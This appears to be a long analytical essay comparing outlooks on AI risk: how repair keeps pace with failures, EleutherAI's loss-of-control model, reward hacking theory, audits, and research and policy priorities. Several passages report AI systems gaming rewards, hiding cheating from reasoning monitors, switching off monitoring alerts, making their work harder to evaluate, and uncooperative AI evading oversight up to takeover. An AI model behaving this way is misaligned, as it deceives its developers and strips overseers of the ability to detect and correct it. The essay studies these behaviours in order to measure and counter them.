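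*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds the same gap in the narrower field of military AI, where a clear chain of command should make control easier to define. It calls for a formal definition and suggests long-term studies that might detect a loss of control before the worst effects arrive. Another project is a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much influence people are losing. Researchers also hope to train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and check how well the models predict later events. If the predictions were good, similar models might help forecast how a policy would change people's influence. Duvenaud says this research is at the "beta" stage.

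Several links in the argument therefore have no direct test. Researchers could study whether governments become less responsive to voters in places where AI has replaced the most workers, and whether companies that automate spend more on lobbying against limits on it. They could also compare similar countries that adopt AI at different speeds. These studies need data from before and after AI adoption, so each year in which no one collects the data makes a slow decline in human influence harder to detect.

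## Whether repair keeps pace with exploitation

Most people who hold a middle position agree that flawed proxies will keep causing failures, but they disagree, mainly about whether people will fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to find and fix most failures, with regulation where market incentives are too weak. Christiano doubts that people will keep noticing what is wrong, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who notice will still have the power to act.

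### The five steps of a repair

To repair a failure, somebody has to notice it, identify its cause, decide to act, change the system or its proxy, and check that the change worked. A delay at any step delays the whole repair.

Errors get harder to notice as AI produces more work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) studies companies that use AI to build AI, and defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap, because AI agents leave extensive logs and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. But agents also produce more code and experiments for people to review, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

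Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects made fewer comments per line of code as output grew, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. The code may have needed less correction, so this doesn't prove that review got worse. But they also quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They think the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

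The source of a failure is hard to find when several agents work together, because one agent's mistake can spread through the others' work and cause the failure much later. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared methods for tracing such failures. All of them were markedly worse at finding the step that went wrong than at finding the agent responsible. Knowing the agent is enough to switch it off, but a lasting fix usually requires knowing the step. However, Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, reports a method that finds the step more accurately than methods based on language models and takes 79 percent less time than the fastest of them.

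Someone with authority then has to decide that the repair is worth making. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how far AI has automated their research, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither has proposed a level at which it would limit the automation. Without a set level, managers can argue for months about what a measure means while it gets worse. Some decisions fall to regulators, who may act too late if people adopt a system very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in principle but had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

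How much work a repair takes depends on where the flaw is. A developer can rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions in an evening, but may have to retrain the model to remove a flaw it learned in training. If the model has already helped build its successor, the successor may need repair too.

Repeating the test that exposed a fault is not enough to check the repair. When Luo and colleagues removed a leaked answer from a benchmark, an agent found another copy. A system might also learn to behave well only on the original test, making the repair look successful when it wasn't.

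### Why cars are easier to repair than feeds

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle causes harm, people can fairly easily trace it to a fault in the product, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Tracing harm back to a social media feed is much harder, and researchers still disagree about what feeds do to people. Competition from TikTok has also pushed other companies to make their feeds rely more on recommendations.

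A harm can affect many people and still be hard to detect. Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that a feed raises the share of users with insomnia from 10 percent to 10.3 percent. On a network with 100 million users, that is 300,000 more people with insomnia, none of whom can tell whether the feed caused it. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 160,000 people in each of two experimental groups to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and they would also need the company's cooperation.

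Transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. It is clear who is to blame in transport today partly because of work that nobody has yet done for feeds.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, but a single product can resemble both. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery to one update, but nobody has counted the bad decisions users made on its advice.

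### A simple model of unrepaired harm

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let $H$ be the amount of unrepaired harm, $e$ the new harm that appears each month, and $c$ the share of existing harm that people repair each month. Each month, $H$ changes by

$$e - cH$$

$H$ stops changing when repairs equal new harm, which happens at $H = e/c$. If $e$ is 10 and $c$ is 0.5, $H$ settles at 20. If $c$ is 0.05, it settles at 200. The two cases look similar at first. Starting from zero, $H$ is 15 after two months with fast repair and 19.5 with slow repair. After a year, it is about 20 with fast repair and 92 with slow repair, which is still less than half the final level for slow repair.

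If $e$ doubles every year while $c$ stays fixed, $H$ eventually doubles every year too. People can prevent this for a while by repairing faster. When $e$ reaches 20, they can hold $H$ at 20 by raising $c$ to 1, which means repairing all existing harm within a month. When $e$ reaches 40, keeping $c$ at 1 leaves $H$ at 40, so to hold $H$ at 20 they would have to repair harm within weeks or cause less of it.

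Correctable accidents have a high $c$ because people notice them and can usually trace the cause. With chronic misallocation, $c$ is low because harm can build up unnoticed, as it could with the hospital software until outside researchers examined it.

In gradual erosion, $c$ may fall as harm accumulates, because the harm weakens the people and institutions that would repair it. Suppose $c$ starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.005 for each unit of harm. With $e$ at 10, $H$ settles at about 28, and with $e$ at 12, it settles at 40. With $e$ at 13, it never settles, because repairs can remove at most 12.5 units a month, and they remove less once $H$ passes 50. A small rise in new harm can therefore turn a stable problem into one that keeps growing, even if nothing dramatic happens in the month when $e$ crosses the threshold.

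The basic model, with its fixed $c$, leaves out thresholds like this one. It also treats all harm as repairable. If 1 percent of new harm is permanent and $e$ is 10, the permanent part grows by 0.1 a month and reaches 12 after ten years, however quickly people repair the rest. If one failure can do enough permanent damage, the average rate of repair is a poor measure of the danger.

### EleutherAI's model of losing control

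EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has published a much more detailed model of whether people can keep control as AI does more of the work of building AI. It divides this work into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct future systems, and uncooperative work, which makes future systems harder to oversee. Each kind tends to lead to more of the same, because today's systems help shape the next ones.

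Cooperative developers, human or AI, sometimes produce uncooperative systems by accident, which the model calls leakage. People and cooperative AI also look for misbehaviour and fix what they find. Uncooperative AI looks for ways to avoid detection. Growing automation makes monitoring harder even if no system tries to hide anything, because there are more complex systems to watch. The share of misbehaviour that people can suppress is

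$$\frac{\text{fixed}}{\text{fixed} + \text{documented but not fixed} + \text{not covered by monitoring}}$$

EleutherAI estimates that this share is now about 28 percent, that monitoring covers half of all misbehaviour, and that 5 percent of AI development work is uncooperative. In its central scenario, the uncooperative share rises to about 25 percent and stays there. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk.

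The uncooperative share can grow out of control because uncooperative work weakens the monitoring that would have limited it. According to the companion post *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a rise of only 3 or 4 percent in how effectively such work reproduces itself leads to a complete takeover in the model. Higher leakage or a much larger advantage for evasion over monitoring can also lead to a takeover. Halving leakage or about tripling monitoring would keep the uncooperative share below 10 percent.

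Fixing known problems about six times faster would also be enough, but only just. No matter how fast the fixes are, they can't bring the uncooperative share below about 8 percent, because people can fix only what they have noticed. EleutherAI estimates from Anthropic's audits that a documented kind of misbehaviour becomes half as common about every four months. In the simple model, this means $c$ is about 0.16 for documented problems and zero for all others.

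These results depend on weak evidence. The figure for monitoring comes from data on computer security and from artificial tests in which monitors caught between 30 and 90 percent of hidden misbehaviour. The model also treats all of today's misbehaviour as able to reproduce itself, although almost none of it can yet. If only a tenth could, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5 percent. But EleutherAI holds the rates of leakage and reproduction constant, which may understate the risk. When it let them fluctuate, the proportion of simulated futures in which the uncooperative share stayed below 10 percent fell from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent. The companion post gives the results little weight as predictions.

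The model also assumes that companies and governments never change their policies in response to what they see. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on such changes. They could accept every equation and still expect a better outcome, because a rise to 25 percent would alarm people long before it was complete.

### A model of unmeasured quality

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that developers can't permanently fix reward hacking. They adapt Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result from economics that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. In their model, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, resources are limited and the tests measure only some of the qualities that people value. Wang and Huang prove that if the tests influence the agent at all, it will put too little effort into the unmeasured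 qualities.

They write the agent's weight on each quality as

$$\text{measured: } \lambda r + (1-\lambda)w \qquad \text{unmeasured: } (1-\lambda)w$$

Here $w$ is how much people value a quality, $r$ is how much the tests reward it, and $\lambda$ is how far the tests drive the agent's behaviour. Suppose there are two qualities, each with $w = 1$, and the tests measure only one, so $r$ is 1 for that quality and 0 for the other. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the agent gives the measured quality a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.6. If each quality improves with the square root of effort, the agent spends 74 percent of its effort on the measured one, when an even split would be best. The theorem shows that some loss is unavoidable, but the loss can be small, as in this example, where total value falls by only about 3 percent.

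A second theorem concerns agents that use many tools. Each tool can interact with every other, so adding tools creates new failures even as developers train models to avoid old ones. The number of things that could go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Suppose each tool and each pair of tools needs one test, and a company writes five tests per tool. With 10 tools, 50 tests cover most of the 55 things to check. With 100 tools, 500 tests cover only about a tenth of 5,050. Wang and Huang think companies are unlikely to increase their testing budgets fast enough to keep up.

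They also conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls, but falling coverage alone doesn't imply this. If the tests in the example above measure one of 100 equally valuable qualities, the loss is only about 0.2 percent, because the agent still spreads most of its effort fairly evenly over the other 99. If the tests also reward the measured quality 100 times as strongly, the loss is about 76 percent. The damage therefore depends heavily on how much optimization pressure falls on the few measured qualities.

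Wang and Huang also suggest that a sufficiently capable agent would spend some of its resources making its work harder to evaluate. Above that level of capability, there may be a "capability trap", a range in which making the agent more capable leaves its principal worse off. If so, better tests might stop helping, because the agent could undermine them faster than people improved them. OpenAI's coding agents did something similar in 2026 when they switched off monitoring alerts.

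The paper presents the threshold and the trap as conjectures, but it proves the results about unmeasured quality and falling coverage. A full proof of the conjectures would need a condition that nobody has shown to hold in general. The conjectures also assume that evaluation never improves as the agent becomes more capable, which is questionable because evaluators can use capable AI too. EleutherAI's model includes this help, and its outcome depends largely on whether the help arrives faster than new ways to evade detection.

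### Signs that repair is falling behind

Time to detection, the most obvious sign to watch, can be misleading. In computer security, the typical delay before an organization detected a break-in fell from about 205 days to about 11, according to figures that EleutherAI cites. Yet the share of break-ins that organizations detected themselves stayed near 43 percent for a decade, and outsiders found the rest. OpenAI, too, noticed the July attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

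Companies can measure how much their monitoring misses by testing it with planted failures. Chan and colleagues propose directing an AI system to sabotage research and seeing whether the usual oversight catches it. If a company plants 20 acts of sabotage and catches 12, it knows it missed eight, which it could not learn from its ordinary incident records. A falling catch rate would be a clear warning, though real sabotage may be harder to find than planted sabotage.

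Companies can also re-examine old models with new tools. Newer versions of an audit that Anthropic uses tend to find more misbehaviour in the same models, which suggests that the earlier versions missed some of it. If each new version found fewer new problems than the last, people could be more confident that they had found nearly everything. If new findings took longer to tail off with each generation of models, misbehaviour would probably be getting harder to detect. A reader of *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* pointed out that a more sensitive audit may also raise more false alarms. If an old audit flagged 20 cases and a new one flags the same 20 and 20 more, the old audit missed half the problems if the extra 20 are all real, and none if they are all false alarms.

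People can tell whether they fixed the cause of a failure or only a symptom by checking whether it recurs. Because an agent that loses one shortcut may find another, it is more useful to count failures with the same motive, such as attempts to learn how a scorer works, than to count only identical failures. It is also useful to record how long each fix lasts. If fixes that once lasted a year begin to last a month, repair is falling behind, even if people make each fix quickly.

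Delays at different steps also add up. Suppose the share of uncooperative work rises by one percentage point a month, a company plans to respond once it reaches 5 percent, and the danger begins at 10 percent. The company has five months to respond. If it needs three months to measure the share and three more to agree on a response and carry it out, it will be a month late, although neither delay seems unreasonable alone.

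How expensive or disruptive it is to switch a system off determines whether people can stop the harm while they look for a better repair. A hospital could measure this by running a ward without its AI system for a day and recording what went wrong. If each year's trial is more expensive or disruptive than the last, the hospital is losing the ability to switch the system off. A company that has dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand might discover a serious fault within an hour and still be using the system a year later.

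## How research priorities change

Funders who agree on every experimental result so far could still spend their money differently, mainly because they disagree about whether harm will come suddenly or gradually. If it comes suddenly, researchers must solve some problems before very capable systems exist, because they won't be able to correct mistakes afterward. If it builds up gradually, they can learn from systems already in use, provided that someone collects the evidence.

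### What each outlook would fund first

The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and thinks the resulting models will overturn today's assumptions about what AI can't do. Someone who believes this would fund research that has to produce results by then, such as ways to detect hidden goals. To practise detection, researchers train a model to pursue a secret goal and deny it when asked, then see whether auditors can find the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and reports that human auditors have succeeded with tools that show what is happening inside a model. AI auditors can pick out odd signals with the same tools but struggle to work out what the model is trying to do. They often do better with the cruder method of writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the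 model continue. Their difficulty with the tools is a problem if progress is abrupt, because human auditors alone may not be able to check very capable systems fast enough.

People who hold the abrupt view would also fund theoretical work on objectives that stay safe however hard a system optimizes them. That work is a lower priority for people who expect to limit the optimization or revise the objective later.

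On the dismissive view, research money should go to faults that customers and regulators already complain about, such as wrong answers and biased decisions. Plenty of this work remains. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk written jointly by the *AI 2027* forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor, says that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, because a system has to handle many rare errors. Fairness research would include changing hospital software to predict illness instead of the cost of care.

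The middle positions give researchers reason to do this work and to study how a proxy that works today might fail later. That means maintaining proxies, measuring what they leave out, limiting optimization pressure and following deployed systems for years.

### Hidden tests and repeated audits

Hidden tests like those Zhao and colleagues used can expose a misleading score, but they become less reliable when a company uses them to choose between models, even if no agent ever sees them. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would pass 70 percent of such tests on average, and gives them all the same 100 hidden tests. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 79 percent by luck. If the company picks that version and advertises its score, it is using the hidden tests as another proxy, and it needs new tests to get an accurate figure.

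In an audit, researchers examine how a system earned its score. Wang and colleagues describe one method in which researchers change only an answer's formatting, then separately damage its content. If the formatting change affects the score more, the evaluator is rewarding appearance. In another method, researchers show an AI judge a group of runs together, some honest and some not. The judge then notices subtle tricks, such as a change to a hidden variable, that it misses when it reads each run alone.

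Researchers have to repeat these audits because systems find new exploits. Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed set of known exploits would test detectors poorly, because developers would tune the detectors to those exploits and miss new ones. They propose training "hacker models" that keep inventing exploits for the detectors to catch. This should help, although a hacker model can't find exploits beyond its own ability.

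Keeping tests secret doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the exam emphasizes subject knowledge over practical skill. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no single correct answer. They think the only sure way to learn whether an AI tool is useful is to build it and have professionals try it in realistic conditions, which takes far longer than running a benchmark.

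### Better rewards and less pressure

Developers can make a reward harder to exploit by including more of what people want in it. They can rate accuracy and tone separately, or use a checklist written for each request. They can also grade each step of a solution, so that a correct answer reached through bad reasoning earns less.

Even a good reward model goes out of date, because training changes the language model until it produces kinds of answers that nobody has compared. Developers can regularly collect new answers, get them compared and retrain the reward model, much like the regular revision in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory.

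Human comparisons are expensive, so some developers use an AI judge or let the model judge itself. The model and its judge may then come to share the same mistakes. In one system that Wang and colleagues describe, the model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge, and the developers still needed human preferences. Other researchers train the two models against each other, updating the reward model on the language model's latest attempts to fool it. This fixes the weaknesses the language model has found, but not necessarily those that nobody has exploited yet.

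A different approach is to discount the reward where it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several estimators of how good each action is, each from a different random starting point. The method also collects several ratings of each action, and it reduces the action's reward when the estimators or the raters disagree. Suppose one action has an average reward of 10 but its ratings vary widely, while every rater gives another action 8. If the disagreement halves the first action's reward to 5, the agent chooses the second.

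In the best case, this cut reward hacking by 93.6 percent in a comparison with nine other methods. Safety violations also stayed close to zero when Singha added random noise of up to 30 percent to the ratings. But the tests used simple grid worlds, simulated robots that hop or walk, and three simulated raters, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot with millions of users.

The method also assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is greatest, which isn't true of every flawed proxy. Insurers recorded patients' costs precisely, but cost was a biased measure of illness. Many ChatGPT users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, and an error that everyone shares produces no disagreement to detect.

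Developers can also limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. They commonly train it to maximize

$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the original model}$$

A larger $\beta$ reduces optimization pressure, but the KL penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is good. Wang and colleagues note that a model can adopt a flattering tone with little increase in KL divergence, so the penalty may barely discourage it.

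Developers can also limit the pressure by making very high scores worth little extra. Suppose one answer scores 6 for politeness and −4 for accuracy, and another scores 1 for each. Both answers total 2. If developers first put each score through a log-sigmoid function, which flattens out at the top, the totals become about −4.0 and −0.6. The second answer now ranks higher because great politeness no longer makes up for inaccuracy. This protects only the qualities that someone scores, so developers still need better proxies.

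### Institutions that use AI

None of these methods would show whether a government has begun to ignore its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues observe that fears of misuse or abrupt takeover motivated most earlier work on existential risk from AI. They want researchers to measure human influence directly, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI mostly makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They would measure AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. For politics, they suggest tracking how complex legislation is, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law.

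These measures are proxies too. Laws can grow more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company could keep its count of AI decisions low by having a manager approve each one without reading it. Researchers would need to check the measures against closer studies of how particular organizations make decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to study how changes in one part of society affect another. If AI replaces workers and the government supports them with generous payments, household incomes may look healthy. But people who once funded the government would now depend on it and have less leverage over it. An economist who studied only incomes would miss this. The agenda includes looking for early warning signs of such effects and for tipping points beyond which people can no longer recover their influence.

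The most ambitious part is what Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems responsive to human values. They admit that nobody yet has a compelling picture of what success would look like, so researchers are still far from turning it into experiments.

Narayanan and Kapoor think current safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and neglects questions "downstream of technical capabilities". For instance, researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it contains only what journalists found newsworthy. It is more likely to include a chatbot that insults a celebrity than a scheduling tool that slowly makes a clinic worse.

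They call for more monitoring of AI in use and for reviews that combine scattered evidence. They also recommend adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with opposing views work on a study together. Policymakers could help by telling researchers which evidence they would act on. Several government bodies have already said they find it useful to know how much risk an openly released model adds.

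One study could serve both agendas. Researchers might follow 50 hospitals for five years and record how often nurses override the software, what happens to the patients, and who can change the software's settings. Narayanan and Kapoor would learn whether the software works in practice, and Kulveit and colleagues would learn whether staff were losing influence over care.

### The case for more research on reward hacking

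Hägele and colleagues argue that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important, because a developer can still train a system on the wrong goal. To make the point, they divide bias, the consistent part of a model's error, into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the difference between what the model does on average and what its training rewards. The second is the difference between what the training rewards and what the developers intended.

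Suppose people want an answer of 10, but training rewards 12. A weak model averages 15 with a variance of 9, so its total error (squared bias plus variance) is 5² + 9 = 34. A stronger model averages exactly 12 with a variance of 1, so its total error is 2² + 1 = 5. The total is much smaller, but four fifths of it comes from the flawed target, and getting better at hitting that target won't remove that part.

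This is an argument, not an experimental finding, because Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had no meaningful flaw of this kind. Most of the criticism of the paper doesn't affect the point about flawed targets, which requires only that models get better at what their training rewards. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, for example, argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. In the comments on RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), one of the paper's authors defended the forecast of erratic failures but made an exception for models trained directly toward a harmful goal.

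The argument gives much less reason to cut research on hidden goals. Reward hacking and hidden goals may not be separate subjects, since Wang and colleagues review evidence that models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive people more broadly. If so, some research on reward hacking is also research on where hidden goals come from.

### Whether repairs teach systems to hide

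The main objection to this research is that it could make failures harder to see. If developers penalize a model whenever they catch it cheating, training rewards cheating they don't notice as much as it rewards honest work.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and its developers can see 80 of the cases. After they train against those 80, the model does 60 of the tasks honestly and hides its cheating on the other 20. The developers now see no cheating, but the model still cheats on 40 tasks, including the 20 they never saw. The training removed most of the cheating, but the developers will think it removed all of it, and they have lost the visible cases that might have led them to the rest.

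Wang and colleagues summarize recent experiments suggesting that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a reward without mentioning the exploit in its written reasoning, and that penalizing suspicious reasoning may make the model leave out the evidence while continuing to cheat. The experiments don't show how often this happens in commercial systems. But if developers trained against the same signs that auditors look for, a fall in detected cheating, like the one Luo and colleagues found in the newest models, is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

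Some repairs avoid teaching the model to conceal bad behavior. For example, deleting a leaked answer from a test removes the chance to copy it. Developers can also keep one monitor out of training and use it only to check the results. Like a hidden test, it will become less reliable if they keep choosing whichever version of the model it rates best.

Researchers are also trying to make honesty easier for the model. In one method, before reinforcement learning begins, they train it to acknowledge misleading hints, which greatly reduces undetected exploits. In another, the model writes a separate confession after finishing a task. It earns a reward for an honest confession, and nothing it admits affects its reward for the task. Other researchers look for signs of cheating in the model's internal activity, which may be harder for it to disguise than its words. But if developers start training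 against those signs, the model might learn to change them too.

### Shared projects and competing ones

The table infers how people with each outlook would treat six kinds of project, given their reasons for concern.

| Project | Abrupt view | Dismissive view | Middle positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading models' reasoning and internal activity | High priority, to find hidden goals | Useful for fixing products | High priority, to trace how proxies fail |
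| Hidden tests and independent audits | Useful, but a capable system may recognize a test | Useful | High priority |
| Updated or uncertainty-aware rewards | Useful if they hold up under extreme optimization | Useful if products improve | High priority |
| Objectives that are safe under extreme optimization | High priority | Little reason to fund | Lower priority |
| Errors and bias in current products | Lower priority | High priority | Useful |
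| Long-term studies of institutions | Probably too slow | Little reason to fund | High priority |

The first two rows have the broadest support. In their joint essay, the *AI 2027* forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor endorse independent audits and research on whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour. They also support research on how to supervise systems whose output people can't easily check, and on how lessons from training carry over to new situations. The essay grew out of a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold the dismissive view, but a company that does would still want to know why its agent made a serious mistake, such as deleting a customer's files.

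Narayanan and Kapoor call research funding an area where compromise is healthy. A funder can pay for both theory and hospital studies, whereas some policies that would help contain a superintelligence would make ordinary harms worse. But skilled researchers' time is harder to divide than money. Someone who can trace a hidden goal inside a model could also investigate why a medical tool fails, but can't do both full-time. Independent researchers also need access to the most capable models, and the companies that own those models control it.

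The two camps also disagree about where an additional researcher would do the most good. According to Asterisk, the *AI 2027* forecasters consider solving alignment extremely important for AI that can do virtually everything people can, while Narayanan and Kapoor trust other controls more.

Uncertainty about when self-improving AI will arrive makes research priorities harder to set. If it arrives in three years, a five-year study of hospitals will finish two years too late. If it doesn't arrive and nobody has started the study, researchers will have lost the chance to record how the hospitals worked before they depended on AI.

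Both camps therefore want measurements that would show early which future is coming, and they have begun to develop some together. Benchmark scores will not be enough, because both camps expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The *AI 2027* forecasters see some of those scores as important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they reveal much about real jobs.

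## How policy priorities change

Governments have to write rules before anyone knows whether harm from AI will come suddenly or slowly. Some rules, such as a duty to report accidents, are useful either way. Others, most clearly rules about who may have powerful AI, help with one kind of harm and make the other worse.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments can attempt this through export controls on chips, licences for building advanced models, or a ban on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would take unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly harsh controls.

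They also expect nonproliferation to make society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, a weakness in one model exposes every product built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a restricted model leaks, a society that relied on the restriction may have few other defences. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the access needed to study the models' safety.

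Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can fully predict. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, because the rest of the thief's plan is in his own software. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor think such defences would also protect people from an AI system pursuing the wrong goal.

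Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation. The third provides more direct protections, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI.

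The remaining group includes open model releases, more competition between AI companies, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

That advice is hard to reconcile with their own principle that a policy should stay harmless if its assumptions prove wrong. A government can merge two regulators again, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Preparing to change course therefore works well for most of this group, but poorly for open releases of the most capable models.

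The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely would make governments more adaptable. It asks whether a government could cut off a terrorist group's money more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It expects corporate AI to become dangerous long before open models do, and says that most real nonproliferation efforts consist of rules for companies or treaties between countries. In its view, such rules can reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of a takeover. A rule that restrains the largest companies may do both, but a licence that only they can afford would concentrate power further.

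### Planning for speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, and they don't think governments can base policy on estimates of its probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes or a precise model of how they would happen. Forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

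The AI Futures Project takes this as advice to give speculative risks a low priority, although it acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor don't explicitly recommend that. It objects that speculative risks can't be clearly separated from ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor cite nuclear war as a risk that isn't speculative, yet on the forecasting site Metaculus the middle half of estimates of the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 percent. They also take the erosion of social trust very seriously, although no one has a precise model of how AI might cause it.

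The AI Futures Project's main example is COVID-19. In early March 2020, some observers extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a disaster. Others thought this forecast relied on too many unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China. People who waited for those assumptions to be confirmed lost time they needed to prepare. The group acknowledges that other alarms proved unfounded, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It asks only that policymakers use their best judgement and not treat great uncertainty as proof of safety.

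This is a good argument against ignoring a risk, but it doesn't show how much a society should give up to reduce it. A reporting duty is a light burden, so even a small chance of catastrophe could justify it. A ban on open models is a much heavier burden and restricts many people who have done nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state must justify such restrictions with reasons that reasonable people can't reject. The AI Futures Project asks in reply whether rules against biased AI would meet that standard.

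### Different remedies for slow harm

Writers who agree that harm will be gradual still want different policies. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure human influence and protect it directly. Their suggestions include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation in important parts of the economy. Kasirzadeh wants governance that covers interacting risks, because separate rules for disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses can fail to address how each makes the others worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want many organizations to build their own defences, with control at the lowest practical level.

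These proposals partly overlap, since Narayanan and Kapoor would also consider taxing AI companies, to fund journalism and the arts. But they want governments to help useful AI spread, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition will push people out of the economy. Giving every company access to good AI would prevent any one of them from dominating, but it would not protect people from the competition among them, and it could make each company replace its workers sooner.

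Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban on dangerous AI. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh agrees about sudden risks but doubts that accidents would work as well for Kasirzadeh's accumulative kind. Before the financial crisis, for example, banks gradually held less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed sturdy until reserves fell too low to absorb a shock.

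Central banks run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a sudden fall in markets. Vredenburgh thinks researchers should develop similar tests of how vulnerable societies are to AI. For instance, a government might ask hospitals, banks and power companies each year how they would cope if a model they all used failed on the same day.

Vredenburgh also doubts that the precautionary principle would produce a ban. Under this principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies that carry a large enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose each new use of AI adds a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator who judges each use separately and rejects anything above 1 percent will approve every application, but after 1,000 independent approvals the combined chance is about 9.5 percent. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge uses separately or together, and she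 expects politicians to take the short view and judge them separately, as they have with climate change.

Waiting for an accident also raises a moral problem. A regulator who kept safety rules weak, hoping a disaster would build support for a ban, would be using the victims as a means to an end. The plan would also work only if the disaster were large enough to change policy but small enough to survive.

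### How 272 specialists rank the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated the severity of risks in their own area.

The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralized power, and false information. Their average scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so the order among them means little. The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe, first if organizations and governments took no new precautions and then if they made practical, cost-effective efforts.

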